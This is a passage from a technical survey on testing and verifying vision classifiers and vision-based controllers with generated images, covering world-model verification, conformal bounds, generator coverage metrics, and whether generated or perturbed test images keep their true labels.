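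Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before hitting a stationary vehicle. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 of them, the method proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. The image generator had four latent variables, each limited to between −0.01 and 0.01. If it was trained on values spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the taxiing study, only one latent code in 100 million would fall within this limit. The proof would then cover little more than one image for each distance.

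*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) proved 6,536 cells of the greyscale braking problem safe and found failures in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The result covers every cell, but only for the GAN that Cai and colleagues had released, which is a poor substitute for the camera. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the GAN's images scored 0.449 against simulator frames not used to train it. Akinwande and colleagues note that it reproduces the average brightness but loses the structure of the scene.

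They therefore trained a different generator, which scored 0.713 with less than a tenth as many parameters. A colour version scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour GAN, and they have settled more than 80% of its cells so far. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. Someone still has to choose the ranges, but an engineer can judge whether a range of lighting is wide enough, which is hardly possible with a GAN's unlabelled codes.

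### From generated images to the camera

None of these proofs establishes how the system behaves with a real camera. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee that links their generator to the camera it replaces. Failures are easier to transfer to the real system than proofs. Akinwande and colleagues cite robotics work in which failures found in a learned world model also appeared in the real system, and an engineer can check any such failure directly. A proof that no failure exists would have to hold for every image the camera might record.

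Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, deal with the gap by assumption. They suppose that every real image, in every state and environment, lies within ε of some generated image, and require the controller to be safe for all images within ε of the support. This combines the two kinds of test, since it allows small pixel changes around every realistic image. If N randomly drawn starting states include V that pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of safety is at least

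V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

With the 2,000 starting states they used and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.03, so a controller that passed from every state would be safe with a probability of at least 97%. But this calculation depends on the assumption, and they give no measured value of ε. For an experiment with a one-tenth-scale physical car, they took a generator trained on simulated driving and adapted it using just 400 photographs of a miniature city. Those photographs are unlikely to show everything the car's camera could see there.

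The gap can also be measured by its effect on the system's path. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, ran each system twice from the same starting state, once with the real camera and once with generated images. They recorded the largest difference δ between the two paths. After k such pairs, they sorted the differences and took the one ranked

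r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pairs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. For a new run from the same distribution of starting states, the difference is no larger than this value with a probability of at least 95%. This technique, conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Enlarging the set of reachable states by that value turns a proof about generated images into a statistical guarantee about the real system.

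The enlargement reduced the method's success most in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The method had confirmed 85% of the starting cells from which every sampled run succeeded, but it confirmed only 13% after the enlargement. The share fell from 93% to 65% for a swinging pendulum, and from 96% to 94% for a car climbing a hill. Small errors grow quickly when a pole is close to falling, so even an accurate generator leaves a wide margin of error.

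The "real" camera in these experiments was a simulator's renderer, and the guarantee holds only for conditions like those of the paired runs. If none of those runs took place in fog, the guarantee does not cover fog. A guarantee that fails at most once in a million runs would require at least 999,999 pairs, because the rank r exceeds k unless k is at least (1 − α)/α. The δ in the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues does not help with rare conditions either, because it averages over all images. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise leaves the step from simulation to the deployed system for future work.

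### Measuring the coverage of diffusion models

Recall is defined as the probability that a random real image lies in the generator's support, though for large image generators researchers estimate it from samples. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) points out that this definition ignores how often the generator produces each image, so snowy images count fully toward recall even if the generator produces one only once in a billion draws.

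Nobody can list the whole support of a large generator, so the usual method approximates it. It converts the images to feature vectors with a trained network and draws a ball around each generated image that reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it falls inside any ball. An isolated generated image has a very large ball, which can cover many real images that the generator couldn't produce. Another score, also called coverage, reverses the roles to avoid this. According to *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025), it draws the balls around real images and measures the share that contain at least one generated image.

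*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports both scores for generators trained on ImageNet.

| Generator | Type | Recall | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| RQ-Transformer | Predicts the image piece by piece | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Both diffusion models do well on recall and coverage, and the older GAN does badly on both. But the two scores rank the models differently: ADM has the highest recall, StyleGAN-XL has the highest coverage, and RQ-Transformer ties for second on recall but comes fourth on coverage.

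The values also vary between studies. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) gives StyleGAN-XL a recall of 0.53 instead of 0.74. It lists 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion-type models and up to 0.62 for its own method, which produces an image in one step. BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN with more layers, has a recall of 0.28 but the highest realism score of the models listed. Choosing a generator for an on-support test by realism alone would therefore favor BigGAN-deep despite its low recall.

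Two papers from November 2026 suggest that even these modest figures may be too generous or too coarse. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) shows that scores based on such balls can stop improving once the balls are large, even as the generated images fill the space more densely. It proposes a score based on average distances to the nearest neighbour, similar to what Katz and colleagues computed for the runway. *CADMA* (2026) argues that geometric scores systematically overestimate recall. They can also give the same value to a generator that omits some kinds of image as to one that produces too few variants of each. A tester would need to know which problem the generator has, because the test can't cover the kinds of image it omits.

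*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes another fix for these scores and quotes a position paper by Räisä and colleagues, who consider every current score of this kind flawed and none suitable for absolute judgements. If they are right, a recall of 0.79 can help someone choose between two generators but can't be read as 79% coverage. The real images used for comparison are also a sample from an existing dataset, commonly 10,000 images, so these scores, like recall in the runway example, can't detect conditions missing from that dataset.

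### Generators trained on the web

Supporters of on-support testing can reply that a generator doesn't need perfect coverage to be useful, since the classifier's test set has gaps too. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so it has only about a 5% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. A billion images from the web would contain about 1,000 examples if the event were equally common there. A text-to-image generator can also combine things that nobody has photographed together. Driving companies can similarly use their world models to generate an elephant on the road.

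Mozumder and colleagues generated dust storms, and Sivakumar and colleagues generated scenes from captions. Both sets of images support this reply because they went beyond what was already available for testing. But neither study measured what share of real operating conditions its generator covered.

Researchers who have tested generators on rare classes have found low recall and coverage. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on images from the web, on rare classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The baseline had a recall of 0.15 and a coverage score of 0.27, and the best of the improved methods reached 0.19 and 0.31. The baseline's precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, was 0.70. Most of its images were therefore plausible, but they showed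 little of the variation within those classes. The absolute scores are unreliable, but if they overestimate recall, as *CADMA* suggests, the true coverage is even lower.

Web photographs also differ from what a deployed camera records. People choose what to photograph and post, usually with the subject in view and in focus, whereas a camera on a wing or bumper records whatever is in front of it, including glare and dirt on the lens. Even a billion web photographs may therefore include few that resemble the images that matter to a particular system.

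A fair test of the reply would be to collect new photographs from the deployed camera and compute recall twice, once for the generator's images and once for the classifier's test set. A generator with a recall of 0.15 would still do better than a test set with a recall of 0.05.

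## Is a misclassified test image a real error?

Even if a generator covers everything a camera will record, some of its images won't show what the tester asked for. A classifier that labels such an image correctly then appears to have made a mistake.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A further condition, label preservation, requires that people choose the same label the test assigned.

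Suppose a tester asks an image generator for a handwritten 9. If it produces a smudge, the image is invalid and has no correct label. If it produces a clear, natural-looking 4, the image is valid and realistic, but the test counts the correct answer "4" as an error. If it produces a 9 in glowing neon, the image looks nothing like MNIST but is still recognizably a 9, so "4" is a real error. Testers should therefore count errors only on images that are valid and preserve the intended label. Realism matters when the tester wants to know whether the deployed system would receive such an image.

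### How false errors add up

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, and 50 of them have the wrong label. The classifier errs on 3% of the other 950, or 28.5 images on average. If it classifies all 50 mislabelled images correctly, the test counts those as errors. That makes 78.5 apparent errors, of which about 64% are false, and the measured error rate is 7.9%, compared with 3% on the correctly labelled images.

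If q is the share of images with the wrong label and e is the classifier's error rate on the rest, then

false share of apparent errors = q / (q + (1 − q)·e)

With q at 5%, the false share is 34% for a classifier that errs on 10% of images, 84% for one that errs on 1%, and 98% for one that errs on 0.1%. The false share rises as classifiers improve because real errors become rarer while the false ones stay at 50 per 1,000 images. To keep the false share below 10%, the generator can mislabel only about 3 images in 1,000 when e is 3%, and about one in 3,000 when e is 0.3%.

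People can remove the false errors by checking the 79 or so apparent errors instead of all 1,000 images. This won't reveal the opposite error, where the classifier gives a mislabelled image the same wrong label and the test counts the answer as right.

A latent search usually produces a higher share of wrong labels than random generation does, because an accurate classifier changes its prediction at about the point where the true label changes. The more accurate the classifier, the more often the search ends at an image that belongs to a different class. Stutz and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the true label stay the same, but few testers can check that.

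### How often generated images keep their labels

Riccio and Tonella tested five programs that generate images a classifier gets wrong. Two change pixels, two use generators, and one redraws the outline of a digit. Each produced 100 images for MNIST and for SVHN, always starting from the digit 5, and all but the outline program produced 20 images of pizza for ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed each image to two of them, and dropped the images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the share of valid images that kept their label.

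| Program | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches and brightness | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The generator's code | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The generator's early layers | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 93% | 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's SVHN result shows why validity isn't enough. People accepted 67 of its 100 images as house numbers, but only about six still showed a 5. A developer who treated all 100 as classifier errors would have been wrong about most of them. The ImageNet figures look much better, but they come from a single class and very few images, with Sinvad's 83% being five images out of six.

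*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method with three kinds of image generator, so that differences in the search couldn't affect the comparison. The generators were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into codes and rebuild them, GANs, and a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. For each task, the search started from up to 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. It then combined and altered their codes, favouring images where the expected class had the smallest lead over the others, and stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

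In total, 364 people judged the results, two per image. The table shows how many misclassified images they confirmed as valid and correctly labelled, out of all those found with the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
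| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 apparent errors, or about a third. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images were counted as unconfirmed when the two people disagreed. The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and found the most confirmed errors on ImageNet, but it did worst on both digit tasks, so a newer generator is not always a safer choice. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it adapted poorly to small, simple images after training on detailed colour pictures.

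Reported figures are better for more recent diffusion methods. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small network to a fixed diffusion model. They train the small network by gradient descent until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label, while a second loss term keeps the image close to its starting point. The classifiers misclassified all of the resulting ImageNet test images, and people judged that 79% of the images kept their original label. The figure was 46% for an earlier diffusion method and 29% for a GAN-based one.

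The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study had 20 usable responses and showed people 20 images from the new method but only four from the earlier diffusion method. Agreement between the raters was only fair. They were asked whether the named object was present, which is easier than choosing a label themselves. Several of the ten classes were sharks and rays, which many people can't tell apart.

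Testers can also make labels more reliable by generating less varied images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved each code w of a GAN towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ at 1 the code doesn't change, and people accepted 11 of 25 MNIST test images. With ψ at 0.6 they accepted 20, but the average visual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the same setting raised the accepted share from 52% to 68%. Lowering ψ reduces coverage because it leaves out images far from the average.

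### Whether an unrealistic image is a fair test

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* that a test image doesn't have to look like a photograph. In their view, people want to trust a classifier on any image that unambiguously shows one of its classes, so every such image it misclassifies reveals a weakness. Weissl and colleagues disagree, and say a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if its object is recognisable.

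The first view is more convincing for counting errors, as the neon 9 shows. A tester can still record an image's realism separately from its label, as Weissl and colleagues did.

Requiring images to be unambiguous excludes many generated pictures. Dunn and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures with BigGAN and kept only those that the tested classifier already labeled as requested. Five judges voted on each picture before the search altered it. In an average experiment, they voted on 192 pictures and rejected 53, or 28%, because the majority didn't see the intended class.

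The judges weren't very consistent either. For one classifier, they rejected 69 of 164 starting pictures in one experiment and 39 of 158 in another, although the two sets were largely the same. Majority voting reduces this kind of noise but doesn't eliminate it.

The judges voted again on the surviving pictures after the search had altered them, so the study could discard changes that altered the true class. The search changed values inside the generator's layers instead of its code. Early layers control coarse features such as an object's shape, and late layers control fine texture. In the first six layers, fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 took an average change of 89, while fooling two adversarially trained versions took only 33 and 29. In the last six layers, it took 7.4 for the ordinary network and 141 and 102 for the adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training on pixel changes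 therefore made the network more robust to fine changes but less robust to coarse ones. The adversarially trained versions were also 18 and 21 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain why they were less robust to coarse changes.

### Checking labels with another model

Many testers filter the images with a model so that they need fewer human judges. The two automatic checks that Riccio and Tonella examined use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. If the VAE can't rebuild an image accurately, the check rejects it as unlike the training data. The checks passed 84% of the generated images and matched human judgments on 78%.

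That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. On ImageNet, both checks passed every image, including those that people rejected as showing no real object. The VAE had learned such a wide range of small features that it could rebuild almost anything. On SVHN, the checks rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines, although people recognised a house number in 46 of the 76 outlines on which the human assessors agreed. Neither check uses the label, so both can pass a perfect 1 that the test labels as a 5. The object detector that Sivakumar and colleagues used checks for the object named by the label, but it also passed some images that didn't show that object.

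A second classifier can check labels, but it may discard real errors. Suppose the tester with 1,000 images uses one to remove every image whose label differs from its prediction. It removes 45 of the 50 mislabeled images, but also misclassifies and removes 3% of the 950 correctly labeled ones. If these include 80% of the tested classifier's 28.5 real errors, only 5.7 real errors remain, along with 5 false ones. The measured error rate is then about 1.2%, far below the true 3%, and almost half of the remaining errors are false. If the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, the filter would remove only about one real error, and the measured rate would be 3.5%, close to the true rate.

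An overlap of 80% is pessimistic for two different networks. In the study by Song and colleagues, other networks misclassified between about 5% and 23% of the failures found for one MNIST network. But the overlap is complete when the tested classifier is also the filter, as it is in several of these studies. Merabishvili and colleagues require the tested classifier to give each starting image the requested label with high confidence. Maryam and colleagues discard starting images that the classifier gets wrong, which removed 34 of the VAE's 100 images for SVHN.

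This rule makes sense because a search for the change that causes an error has to start from an image the classifier gets right. Some of the discarded images are also bad pictures. But others may be clear digits that the classifier got wrong without any search, and those are the easiest failures for a user to run into. Showing people a sample of the discarded images would reveal how many are clear digits.

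### Pixel changes that alter the true label

The pixel test assumes that a small enough change can't alter the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, found the one closest to the test digit, and used it to alter the test digit within the l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

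| Limit on each pixel | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The usual limit on pixel changes for MNIST is 0.3. With changes up to that size, a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on about a quarter of the digits. The pixel test would count each of these as a failure, so the classifier's robust accuracy could be no higher than about 74%. With a limit of 0.4, it could be no higher than about 12%.

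One network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4. On the digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer even when the correct answer has changed. Wrong labels made the classifier look much better than it is here, whereas a generator's wrong labels mostly make a classifier look worse.

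Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is so tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good guide to whether the digit is an 8, though it is presumably a poor guide in general. Changes of 0.4 don't affect that number much. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

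A better measure of distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

For natural images, the clearest evidence comes from changes much larger than the usual limits allow. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on that dataset, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

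The problem does appear at 8/255 when the network is very robust. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network and had three members of their team and GPT-4 label them. They called an image valid if at least two of the four chose the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's apparent errors. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable object of another class.

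Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what the picture shows, because a faint pattern is enough to fool them. Faint patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attack has to change the picture's content. False errors therefore become more common in the pixel test too as classifiers improve.

Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The second figure may be too high, because a different change within the same limit might fool the network while the label stays correct. The study was also small, and its human judges had helped build the network. Still, wrong labels explain only a minority of the errors at 8/255, whereas at 0.4 on MNIST they make the score almost meaningless.
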